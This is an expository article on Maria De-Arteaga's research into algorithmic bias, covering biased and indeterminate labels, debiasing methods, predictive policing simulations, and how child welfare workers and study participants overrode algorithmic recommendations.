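# Maria De-Arteaga on algorithmic harms and technical debiasing

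## Where De-Arteaga says algorithmic harm comes from

Maria De-Arteaga is a Colombian machine learning researcher who studies bias in predictive systems and how people use the systems' recommendations. Such systems find statistical patterns in past records and use them to score new cases, such as job applicants, borrowers or patients. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study when those scores put some groups at a disadvantage and what to do about it.

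De-Arteaga studied mathematics at the Universidad Nacional de Colombia while working as an investigative journalist, then earned a doctorate in machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. She joined the University of Texas at Austin in 2020 and moved to the business school Esade for the 2025–26 academic year. She came to the field through journalism. Huber (2021) recounts in *Machine Learning for Social Good* that she searched through hundreds of contracts and spreadsheets about a highway through the Amazon, looking for gaps between what contractors had promised and what they delivered, and wanted a faster way to find them.

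De-Arteaga's doubts began during her doctorate. In *Fighting Bias in Machine Learning*, an interview with her business school, Texas McCombs, she describes a project on patterns of sexual violence in El Salvador. The patterns could have informed sex education policy, but the data came only from people who reported, and people often didn't report because they distrusted the authorities who collected the data. A well-meant policy based on those records risked failing a community that institutions had already failed.

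A few terms recur throughout her work. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as "was hired". A proxy label replaces the outcome that matters when nobody can observe it, as when a model predicts medical spending instead of medical need. Group fairness means that a chosen statistic of a model's predictions is equal across groups, such as women and men. The statistic might be the share of each group that the model selects, or the true positive rate, which is the share of people in a category whom the model correctly places there. Technical debiasing means changing data, training or outputs to improve a model's score on a fairness measure. In decision support, a model advises a person who makes the final decision.

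### The question a model answers

In a 2022 interview for AIhub's *New voices in AI*, De-Arteaga made her central claim that there is a gap between what people think an algorithm estimates and what it actually estimates. She gives the example of a hiring tool that estimates which candidates would most likely have been hired before, though people often describe its score as the probability that a candidate will succeed in the job.

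In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women applied for a job that all 200 could do well, and recruiters hired 60 of the men and 30 of the women. A model trained on the label "was hired" reproduces those decisions exactly, so its accuracy against that label is 100%. Its true positive rate is also 100% for both sexes, because it finds everyone the recruiters hired, so it passes that test of group fairness. But the employer wanted to know who could do the job well, and the model finds only 60% of the qualified men and 30% of the qualified women. A second model that correctly recognises all 200 as qualified would be marked wrong on 110 of them when checked against the hiring records.

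Label bias (errors in recorded labels that differ systematically between groups) therefore distorts measurements of fairness as well as the model. A debiasing method that equalises true positive rates has nothing to correct in the first model. Equalising selection rates would bring in more women, because those rates don't depend on the labels, but the old recruiters' preferences would still determine which women were selected. De-Arteaga and her co-authors have studied one form of this remaining problem, social norm bias, which is a model's tendency to favour people within a group according to how closely they follow gender or other norms.

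An employer could predict something closer to success, such as managers' performance reviews, but those are also human judgements and may carry the same prejudice. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) addresses models that use past hiring decisions as a proxy for applicant quality. Isley and colleagues propose describing each application along meaningful dimensions taken from the domain, which guards against signals that merely reflect the evaluators' bias. They report that this reduces label bias under plausible conditions, with evidence from applications to a large master's programme. Technical methods can therefore sometimes correct for bad labels, though somebody still has to choose the right dimensions.

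### From data to deployment

Labels are one of several places where bias can enter. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022), a review written for operations researchers, describes six sources of bias across the data, modelling and deployment stages.

Three of the six sources lie in the data. The first is who appears in them. Clinical trials have mainly enrolled white patients, so a treatment rule learned from them may fail for others. The second is how the data describe people. Asking patients whether they have a "red rash" is a useful predictor only for some skin colours. Predictors can also come to differ more between groups after deployment. For example, once a college relies on a standardised test, applicants with money pay for tutoring and retake it. The third source is the label. The review's main case is a US healthcare algorithm,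 which Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019, that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. Because less money went to Black patients with the same level of need, the model rated them healthier than equally sick white patients.

Modelling choices can cause harm even when every group appears in the data in its true proportion. Developers usually optimise average performance and limit a model's complexity so that it does not memorise noise. If the symptoms that predict a disease differ by skin colour, a model limited to a few patterns will learn those of the larger group. The prediction task itself can also be the problem. Some products claim to infer personality from a photograph of a face, which repeats the premise of physiognomy, a debunked theory once used to support scientific racism. De-Arteaga and colleagues call bias mitigation "ill-posed" in such cases because no fair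 version of the prediction exists.

The last source appears only when people start using the model. If they have discretion to depart from its recommendations, they can err by following the model despite available evidence that it is wrong (automation bias) or by disregarding useful advice (algorithm aversion). They may also do either more often for one group than for another. For example, a model might recommend detention for 30 of 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges accept all of those recommendations but override 10% of the recommendations to release in one group and 30% in the other, they detain 7 more people in the first group and 21 more in the second. The totals are then 37 and 51, a disparity that an audit of the model alone would not find.

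The review cites studies in which this kind of uneven adherence widened disparities in incarceration between Black and white defendants and between socioeconomic groups. It adds that discretion can also narrow disparities, and De-Arteaga told AIhub about a child welfare agency where it did.

Theoretical work also supports studying the person and the model together. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) compares a model that decides alone with one that advises a person who holds a biased prior belief about a group. Withholding group membership from the model may reduce disparities when the model decides alone, but may have no effect or increase them when it only advises. One explanation is that when the prediction leaves out group information, the person relies on their biased belief instead. The result covers one specific kind of biased decision-maker, so it shows that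 this can happen but doesn't estimate how often.

The review then matches remedies to sources. One remedy is post-processing, which debiases a model after training, usually by setting a different decision threshold for each group.

| Source of bias | Main remedy in the review | Its caution |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative sample | Collect data differently | Collection needs informed consent |
| Measurements that predict better for some groups | Modify the algorithm to capture group differences | Regulation may forbid different treatment |
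| Biased or proxy labels | Reformulate the problem, or find a less biased outcome | Training constraints and post-processing may mislead, because most treat the label as the truth |
| Objective that favours the majority | Modify the algorithm | Over-reliance on chosen metrics can hide the problem |
| Prejudiced assumption in the task | Reconsider the task | The answer may be not to build the technology |
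| Uneven use by people | Monitor after deployment, and design the model to complement its users | Testing the algorithm alone will not suffice |

Changing the algorithm is the leading remedy for two of the six sources of harm, and it may help with others. This is the most precise statement of the view that correcting a model is often not enough, and De-Arteaga made it with two co-authors. It is an expert judgement based on published cases, and the review did not test the remedies against each other.

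### Whether fairness costs anything

Businesses often resist these remedies on the ground that fairness must cost them something. The reasoning comes from optimisation. Let *U* be the utility that a firm measures, such as profit, let *M* be all the models it could use, and let *F* be those in *M* that meet a fairness constraint. Since *F* is part of *M*, the best model in *F* cannot beat the best in *M*:

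max *U* over *F* ≤ max *U* over *M*

The inequality is correct, but it allows the two utilities to be equal, and it concerns utility as measured on the available data. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that people who infer an inherent trade-off from it assume four things: that the utility function is strictly convex, which leaves a single best solution; that the sample is unbiased; that the objective matches what the business wants, without measurement error; and that deployment does not affect later utility. The sources of bias in their taxonomy often violate these assumptions. For example, a bank that underestimates women's likelihood of repaying treats them unfairly and also forgoes profitable loans.

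Good evidence supports the possibility of a tie. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that models frequently differed by about 20% in disparate impact, a measure of unequal selection between groups, while their accuracy almost always differed by less than 5%. A developer could therefore usually pick the least discriminatory model with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was random forest models on US mortgage data, where that choice might lower accuracy by about 5%. The experiments used small public datasets, and the results may differ on lenders' own data.

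Better data can improve accuracy and fairness at once. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied property tax assessment with 26 million sales from 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. Assessors with sparse data tend to pull their estimates towards the local average, which overtaxes cheap homes and undertaxes expensive ones. When the researchers added property characteristics to simulated assessment models, gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Property tax is a favourable setting because sale prices are an unusually good label for market value, and existing assessments are poor enough to leave room for improvement in both. Smith and colleagues note that earlier research found trade-offs in criminal justice, child welfare, hiring and advertising.

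For public services, the review cites *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), in which Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani found negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy when models allocated scarce resources. The finding held across several policy areas and with protected groups of different relative sizes.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a post-processing method in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to education. The method reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and domain that started with a large gap, and increased it in 3 of the 4 that started out nearly fair. All five failures in the first group reversed under one of two checks on the measurement. An organisation that applies a correction by default could still end up less fair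 than before.

None of this evidence measures utility in the review's sense, such as profit. In 2022 the review noted that field evidence on the costs and benefits was missing. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) comes closer by using a model to estimate a lender's profit. It cut the disparity in the effort that loan applicants face by more than 80%, with only a modest fall in profit. The review also suggests that, in the longer term, unfairness damages a firm's reputation or discourages people from investing in their own skills. These effects are harder to test, and there is less evidence for them here.

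It is therefore fair to call the assumed trade-off "often mistaken", but not always mistaken. As the invented hiring case illustrates, a measured loss of accuracy may not be a real loss when the labels are biased.

The review acknowledges that some costs are real. It uses legal scholar Deborah Hellman's distinction between injustices that make a prediction inaccurate and those that an accurate prediction carries forward. The retailer Staples set online prices partly by how far customers lived from competitors' shops, and low-income customers ended up paying more. Correctly estimating their willingness to pay would not have prevented this. Equal treatment might well have cost Staples money, and whether the company should bear that cost is a question of values that better estimates can't settle.

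### When she would not use a model

De-Arteaga's scepticism has limits. She told AIhub that she is most excited by finding patterns in data and using them to help experts decide. She designs algorithms herself, and told Texas McCombs that she wants them to improve both the quality and the fairness of experts' decisions. In the AIhub interview, she said that once she understands a harm, the next step is sometimes to develop a new algorithm and sometimes to recommend against using that type of algorithm for that type of decision. Esade's announcement of her 2025–26 appointment listed the same interests: how people interact with algorithms, human-AI augmentation and fairness.

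The review would rule out a model when its task rests on a prejudiced premise, such as the idea that faces reveal character. De-Arteaga gave a broader rule in a 2023 interview with UT Austin, saying that people should not deploy a technology in high-stakes settings if they do not understand it well enough to regulate it. She accepted that legislators who do not understand a technology may regulate it badly, but disagreed with those who say it is therefore too early for rules. She also named the compounding of inequality as the most pressing ethical concern about AI, by which she meant that a model can enlarge existing disadvantages as well as repeat them.

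Her own research shows a difficulty with that rule. Part of what she knows about how people handle bad advice comes from a child welfare tool that malfunctioned while in use. Trials in which nobody acts on the scores could reveal many of a model's errors beforehand, but much less about how call workers respond to a wrong score when a family's case depends on it.

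## Computational studies of biased labels and debiased models

Biased labels also distort any test that relies on them, so De-Arteaga and her co-authors have built settings in which they know the right answer or can at least compare several plausible ones. Most of this work uses simulations and existing datasets, so it can isolate a cause of harm but not measure how much harm a system does once people use it.

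### Unreported crime in Bogotá

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will concentrate, so that police can patrol those "hot spots". Critics had shown that a model trained on arrests can keep sending officers to neighbourhoods where they already make many arrests. Developers replied that their products relied on victims' reports instead. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether using victims' reports solves the problem.

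If victims in one district report crime at half the rate of victims in another, the first district must have twice as much crime to have the same number of police records. A survey of Bogotá residents covering the first half of 2014 found that 13% of victims in Usaquén district had reported the crime, compared with 28% in Kennedy. At those rates, 100 crimes in each district would produce 13 records in Usaquén and 28 in Kennedy.

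Nobody has a list of the unreported crimes, so the researchers simulated one. They used a self-exciting point process, a kind of model with roots in seismology, in which each crime briefly raises the chance of another nearby, much as an earthquake triggers aftershocks. The expected rate of crime at place (*x*, *y*) and time *t* is:

λ(*x*, *y*, *t*) = μ(*x*, *y*) + Σ *g*(*t* − *t*ₖ, *x* − *x*ₖ, *y* − *y*ₖ)

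Here μ is a background rate, and the sum adds a contribution *g* from every earlier crime *k*. This contribution fades with time and distance. The researchers simulated six years of crime and thinned it to match each district's population and the share of residents who said in the survey that they had been victims. They then kept each crime as "reported" with its district's probability from the survey.

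They fitted one model to all the crimes and another to the reported ones. On each of 189 test days, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city. The model fitted to all crimes chose roughly the right number of hot spots in every district. On average, the model fitted to reported crimes chose 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén and 126.1% in Kennedy.

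The minimum amount of true crime among selected squares also varied by district. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims reported crimes, the lowest-crime square the model selected had on average 2.7 times as much true crime as its counterpart in Kennedy. The reporting rates alone would give a ratio of about 1.9, so other features of the simulation, such as how crime clusters within districts, probably contribute.

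This was close to a best case for the software, because the fitted model had nearly the same form as the process that generated the crimes. A much simpler model, a moving average of past crimes in each square, produced similar disparities.

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate. This produced about the right number of hot spots in many districts, but not necessarily in the right squares. Every square in a district received the same correction, although the amount of crime missing from the data varied from square to square. A finer correction would need separate surveys of hundreds of small areas. Victim surveys also usually record where people live, which may not be where the crime happened.

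The errors did not follow class lines. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while the districts with too many predicted hot spots included working-class Kennedy and middle-class Antonio Nariño. The simulation left out the effect of the patrols themselves, which might deter crime or change people's willingness to report it, so it is better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size.

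*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), a later simulation of Baltimore, still applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood and lists this among its limitations. Police records alone cannot supply each neighbourhood's reporting rate. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for places whose records diverge from those of similar places, but cautions that this divergence is not an estimate of missing crime.

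### When more labels make things worse

Collecting more data is a common remedy for a biased model. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested whether this works when the new labels carry the same bias as the old ones. They studied active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which cases people should label next. Three of their five selection strategies included a fairness goal, such as favouring the group for which the model currently performs worse.

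Their first dataset came from the 1994 US census, and its label records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men do, but only a tenth of the women. The label is accurate for income but biased if used as a proxy for skill or economic contribution. To imitate such a case, the researchers made a second set of labels, switching randomly chosen low-earning women to the positive class until both sexes had the same share of positives.

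A hypothetical model that puts everyone in the low-income class shows why the two sets of labels disagree. By the recorded labels, it is correct for 90% of women and 67% of men, so it appears to serve women better. By the corrected labels, it is correct for 67% of both. By those labels, a model that also learns to recognise high-earning men will do better for men than for women, though the recorded labels may still show the opposite.

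The experiments produced this reversal. Of the five strategies compared, the one that looked fairest was actually the least fair. Under one fairness-aware strategy, the model seemed more accurate for women than for men, with the gap shrinking as labels accumulated. Measured against the corrected labels, it was less accurate for women, and the gap was growing. A fairness constraint computed on the recorded labels can't fix this, because it treats men as the disadvantaged group and directs new labels towards helping them.

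Li and colleagues found the same patterns in 1,471 Twitter posts that crowd workers had judged for offensive language. Earlier research had found that annotators too often mark posts in African American English as offensive. For each post, Li and colleagues kept the judgement of whichever worker showed the largest disparity between dialects, and compared it with labels from workers whom the original researchers had told to consider context. They deliberately constructed a worst case, and the income labels were partly artificial, so the results show that an audit can reach the wrong conclusion but not how often real audits do. The researchers do not conclude that collecting data is futile.

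Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, study calibration as a fairness constraint, which requires that a risk score of, say, 30% correspond to the same real frequency in every group. They prove that enforcing calibration on biased labels necessarily leaves the groups miscalibrated on the true labels. They also propose a partial remedy, a training penalty that reduced the disparity by up to 7.2% across eight datasets without a significant loss of accuracy.

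### Labels that nobody can recover

In the experiments above, the researchers had a better set of labels for comparison, but sometimes no such set can exist. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors must judge whether they could wake. If doctors expect no recovery, families usually agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Nobody can then find out whether that patient would have recovered with more time.

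In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) examined the records of 2,676 such patients at one US hospital. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of them, so the true outcome was known for only 1,026. They call this problem label indeterminacy, meaning that some true labels are unknowable and every way of filling them in rests on an arbitrary choice or an unverifiable assumption.

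They trained ten models that differed only in how they treated the unknown labels. Some used ratings from a panel of 38 specialists. Three specialists reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chances if treatment had continued. All ten models performed almost identically on patients with known outcomes. Their AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who recovered above one who did not, ranged from 0.921 to 0.927.

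The models' predictions differed greatly for patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for withdrawing treatment. The table shows, for six of the ten models, the share of these patients whose predicted chance of recovery would fall below that threshold.

| Treatment of the unknown labels | What it assumes | Share below the threshold |
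|---|---|---|
| Record every such patient as unable to recover | Doctors made no mistakes | 52.0% |
| Use the panel only where all three experts saw almost no chance | Experts who agree are right | 43.9% |
| Leave these patients out of training | They resemble the patients who stayed on treatment | 30.1% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient who stayed on treatment | The data capture the similarities that matter | 23.4% |
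| Average the three expert ratings | An average of conflicting views is meaningful | 6.9% |
| Take the most optimistic rating | The optimist is right | 0.6% |

For 323 patients, at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, so shifting all of one model's scores up or down would not make them agree.

The researchers converted each expert's rating to the top of its range, so that "5–10%" became 10%. This probably exaggerates the spread, because it makes the models based on ratings more optimistic. But the models that used no ratings still ranged from 23.4% to 52.0%. No doctor acted on any of these predictions, so the study can't show how many treatment decisions they would have changed.

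Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that better methods for estimating missing labels do not solve the underlying problem. They suggest predicting something observable that still helps the doctor, such as how specialists have judged similar cases or whether specialists tend to disagree about them.

### What remains after debiasing

Accurate labels do not guarantee a fair model. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations and trained models to infer each person's occupation from the text. A recruiter might use such a model to search the web for candidates. The researchers took each label from the biography's opening sentence, which stated the person's job, and removed that sentence before training.

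For each occupation, the researchers measured the difference between women's and men's true positive rates. Women tended to have the lower rate in occupations with few women. The correlation between this gap and the share of women in an occupation was 0.85 for a simple model based on which words appear in a text. Deleting names and gendered pronouns narrowed the gaps without reducing overall accuracy, but the correlation fell only to 0.74 because other words still carried information about gender.

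Such a gap compounds an existing imbalance. Let π be the share of women in an occupation, and let *T*<sub>w</sub> and *T*<sub>m</sub> be the true positive rates for women and men. The share of women among the people whom the model correctly identifies is:

π*T*<sub>w</sub> / (π*T*<sub>w</sub> + (1 − π)*T*<sub>m</sub>)

This is smaller than π whenever *T*<sub>w</sub> is smaller than *T*<sub>m</sub>. In an invented example, 150 of 1,000 surgeons are women, and the model recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men, which gives 90 women and 680 men. Women are 15% of the surgeons but 11.7% of those a recruiter using the model would see. If the original imbalance came from discrimination, the model adds to the injustice.

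Post-processing can equalise the two rates by setting a different threshold for each gender. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, used the same biographies to investigate what this leaves untouched. Their measure has three steps:

1. They trained a "norm scorer" to predict whether a biography had used "she" or "he" after they removed names and pronouns. They weighted the data so that it could not simply learn which jobs each gender holds. A high score means that the text resembles the women's biographies in the dataset. The scorer's word weights agreed fairly well with people's ratings of how feminine or masculine 600 words are, with a correlation of 0.68.
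2. Within each occupation, they took only the women and compared two rankings, one by norm score and one by the occupation model's confidence that the woman held that job. A negative rank correlation means that the model favoured women whose biographies read more like men's.
3. They then tested whether this correlation varied with the share of women across the 28 occupations. A high value in this last step, the "norm association", means that the model favours masculine writing more strongly in male-dominated jobs and feminine writing more strongly in female-dominated ones.

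The table shows their results with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on its use. The gender gap summarises the differences in true positive rates across all occupations.

| Method | Accuracy | Gender gap | Norm association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-processing | 0.97 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Separate model for each gender | 0.94 | 0.060 | 0.82 |
| Reweighting the training data | 0.94 | 0.061 | 0.77 |
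| Fairness constraint during training | 0.88 | 0.035 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial training | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Post-processing eliminated the gender gap but left the norm association at 0.85, the same as without debiasing. Adversarial training, which penalises a model when a second model can infer gender from its predictions, reduced the association to 0.55 but left a gender gap of 0.15. An organisation that compared methods only by the gender gap would choose post-processing and miss the remaining bias.

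Post-processing fails here because group thresholds can change how many women pass but cannot change their order. Suppose a model gives three women surgeons, Ana, Beth and Carla, scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and Ana's biography reads most like a man's. With a threshold of 0.7, only Ana passes. Lowering the threshold for women to 0.5 adds Beth, and lowering it to 0.3 adds Carla. No single threshold for women can select Carla without also selecting Ana and Beth.

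Some of the association might be legitimate. The word "computer" leans masculine in these data, but it is also a sensible clue that someone is a software engineer. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a norm scorer that ignored words relevant to the occupation. The association fell from 0.85 to 0.60 for post-processing and from 0.55 to 0.13 for adversarial training. With BERT, the most advanced language model they tried, the association for post-processing fell from 0.46 to about zero. The evidence for social norm bias is much stronger for the simpler models.

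All of these classifiers are now outdated, and their numbers are not estimates for current language models, which can also write biographies. Neither study followed a recruiter or a job applicant. The point about thresholds still holds for any model because it depends only on the order of the scores.

### Technical repairs and their assumptions

De-Arteaga has also helped to design methods for correcting labels. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) used records from a child maltreatment hotline. The hotline's call workers decide which reports warrant a visit, and an existing model advised them by predicting whether the authorities would later remove the child from home. Removal is a narrow proxy for risk, since many children in danger can be helped without separating the family.

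The researchers propose learning from the call workers' decisions where the workers agree and from the recorded outcome elsewhere. Usually only one worker handles each report, so the researchers have to infer agreement. They train a model to predict the workers' decisions, then estimate how strongly each worker's past decisions influence each prediction. If the model's confidence is high and doesn't depend on just one or two workers, the method treats the workers as consistent and uses their judgement as the label. This significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that the original label had missed.

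The method assumes that consistent experts are correct, but they might share a prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone cannot show whether they do, and suggest checking whether the inferred judgements differ between demographic groups, which would be a warning sign. The cardiac arrest study, which De-Arteaga co-wrote four years later, includes similar methods among its ten and classes their assumption as unverifiable. Learning from expert agreement is therefore most defensible when there are independent reasons to trust the experts.

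Decoupled confident learning instead looks for individual labels that are probably wrong. Texas McCombs describes the work as the job market paper of Yunyi Li, whose doctorate De-Arteaga co-advised. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) presents an early version. The method trains a separate model for each group and uses it to score cases that the model did not see in training. Within each group, it averages the scores of positively labeled cases and of negatively labeled cases separately. It then flags any negative case that scores at least as high as the positive average, and any positive case that scores no higher than the negative average.

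For example, if posts about older people that annotators marked as hateful score 0.7 on average, the method flags a post about older people that scores 0.8 but is labelled "not hateful", and someone can then remove or recheck it. Training the models separately matters because hatred towards different groups takes different forms, and a single model would mostly learn the patterns of the largest group. In a synthetic test where 40% of the minority's positive cases had the wrong label, the standard single-model method left more of these errors in the minority's data than random deletion did, while the decoupled version removed far more of them.

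*Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2025) extended the tests on hate speech. Its method found more of the wrong labels than earlier methods did and improved results for every group. This is good evidence that technical debiasing can work on the labels themselves. The method's theoretical guarantees require that, within a group, the chance of an error depend only on the true label. That condition would fail if annotators overlooked hateful posts mainly when the posts contained unfamiliar slang.

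The method also requires data on which group each case concerns, and testing it requires a second, more reliable set of labels. Li and colleagues note that datasets with all of this are rare. The one they used contains annotators' direct judgments of whether each post was hate speech, which served as the possibly biased labels, and measurements of hatefulness along eight dimensions, which served as the more reliable ones. Nobody could create such a dataset for the cardiac arrest patients whose doctors withdrew life support, so there was no way to check whether the method had flagged the right labels.

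## Field and laboratory studies of people who can override an algorithm

In the computational studies, nobody acted on a model's output. When people do, the outcome depends on when they follow the model, and they can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much, has been studied mainly in cockpits and medical diagnosis. It includes errors of omission (failing to act because the system raised no alarm) and errors of commission (acting on a false alarm). Algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, appears mostly in forecasts of human behaviour, such as which students will do well on an MBA course, and it grows when people see an algorithm repeat a mistake. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) looked for both tendencies at a child welfare hotline.

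### The Allegheny County hotline

At the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers decide whether to "screen in" a family for investigation or to screen it out. They have the caller's account and hundreds of items of administrative data about the family, which are hard to use systematically. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to condense those records into one number. It scored a call in four steps:

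1. One model estimated each child's probability of removal from home, and another estimated the probability that someone would report the child again.
2. The tool converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of cases.
3. The worker saw the highest score from either model for any child in the call.
4. If any child had a removal score of 18 or more, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, the worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

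For example, if an only child scored 17 for removal and 19 for a new report, the worker would see 19 but could screen out the call without a supervisor's approval. The county has since replaced this version, in which a new report was a poor proxy label for serious abuse or neglect. Its Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions predict removal alone, because a high score for a new report could reflect something else.

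After the launch, the county discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some of the model's inputs. Workers had therefore seen wrong scores on many calls, which no one could ethically have arranged as an experiment. The researchers compared the scores shown to workers with corrected scores they recalculated later.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors analysed 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate. Workers took the tool into account. They screened in 58% of calls with a corrected removal score of 18 or more before the launch and 71% after it, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%.

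Workers did not follow the tool blindly either. They screened in 66% of the calls that the tool showed as mandatory, but 57% of those that it wrongly showed as mandatory. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had underestimated and about 30% of the others, although the displayed scores were similar. The investigations supported those choices. The county offered services to the family in more than half of the underestimated calls that workers screened in, compared with 15% of the other screened-in calls in that range.

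### Whether workers detected the errors

In a 2022 extension of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used regressions to account for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Their sample was larger and its screening rates were higher, so percentages from the two papers are not interchangeable. Their appendix gives counts for the 10,946 referrals after the launch, which show how lopsided the glitch was:

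| | Marked as mandatory | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Should have been marked | 891 | 1,958 |
| Should not have been marked | 41 | 8,056 |

The tool failed to mark 69% of the calls it should have marked, but it wrongly marked only 41 calls. The glitch was therefore a good test of errors of omission but a poor test of errors of commission.

The evidence on omission is strong. Workers screened in calls that should have been marked mandatory at the same rate whether or not they saw the mark. When the tool showed too low a score, workers' odds of screening in the call were about 1.7 times those for a comparable call with the same corrected score and no error. After an investigation, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high.

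The evidence on commission is much weaker. With only 41 calls, the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the difference between 57% and 66% could easily be chance. The extension also found hints of automation bias. Workers seemed to screen in wrongly marked calls more often than similar unmarked ones, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services, but neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Both patterns could be real if a false mark sways workers, but less than a correct one does.

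Even the result on omission does not show that anyone noticed a wrong score. The glitch did not affect calls at random, and the higher rate of services suggests that the underestimated calls were riskier than even their corrected scores indicated. Workers who relied on the caller's account and the family's records, and gave the score little weight, would have produced much the same pattern. Workers probably did not ignore the tool altogether, since their decisions changed after its launch, but the study was retrospective and had no comparison group without the tool.

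The corrected score predicts removals and new reports, which depend on what officials and callers decide to do, so it too is an imperfect measure of a child's risk. Officials also decide whether to offer services, and they do so only for families that someone has investigated. Fogliato and colleagues therefore have good evidence that workers used relevant information missing from the displayed score, but they could not measure whether children were safer as a result.

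### Disparities with and without the workers

The extension also compared the workers' decisions with a simulation in which the tool alone made the screening decisions. The simulation screened in the highest-scoring calls until it reached the workers' overall screen-in rate.

| Who decided | Calls involving a Black child | Other calls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
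| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The workers avoided the wider racial gap that full automation would have produced, but the existing gap did not shrink. For children in poorer neighbourhoods, the gap was 11 points in the simulation, 5 points for workers before the tool and 1 point for workers with it. The launch had no significant effect on that gap in the regressions.

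Uneven overrides have widened disparities in some courts, so the researchers checked whether workers responded to the scores differently by race and found no sign that they did. They attribute the smaller gap to workers' use of information other than the score, such as what the caller said. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the regressions, since nobody recorded how workers reached their decisions.

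The simulation used the scores workers saw, including the wrong ones, so a repaired tool might have produced a different gap. Equal screening rates are not necessarily fair, because the need for investigation may differ between groups.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examined more than a million investigations in 121 US counties. After counties adopted risk-scoring tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children, but more often among low-income children and those at high risk.

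### Explanations that shift errors

Policymakers often hope that a model will be easier to correct if its recommendations come with explanations. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl tested this in a controlled experiment, reported in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022, final version 2024). They recruited 600 members of the public online and asked each to read 14 short biographies from the "Bias in Bios" data and decide whether each one described a professor or a teacher. All participants saw the same recommendations from a model and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

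The researchers chose the biographies so that 6 of the 14 recommendations were wrong. All six errors followed gender stereotypes, marking three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no explanation, highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", or highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "she". The highlights came from two real models that used different vocabularies but made the same 14 recommendations.

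Participants who saw the gender words overrode the model more often than those who saw the job words. Gallaga's summary for Texas McCombs, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points. The participants who saw the gender words were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. Average accuracy was 59.5% with no explanation, 56.9% with job words and 58.0% with gender words, and these differences were not statistically significant. Accepting every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 57%.

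Highlighting gender words nevertheless made the results look fairer. Without an explanation, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men. Highlighting gender words halved this gap, from 19.3 to 9.7 points, partly because participants made more mistakes about men, while highlighting job words widened it. Participants seem to have reacted to how fair they thought the model was. Those who rated it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who rated it fairest. An organisation that wanted people to accept a biased model could therefore choose an explanation that shows only words that seem relevant to the job.

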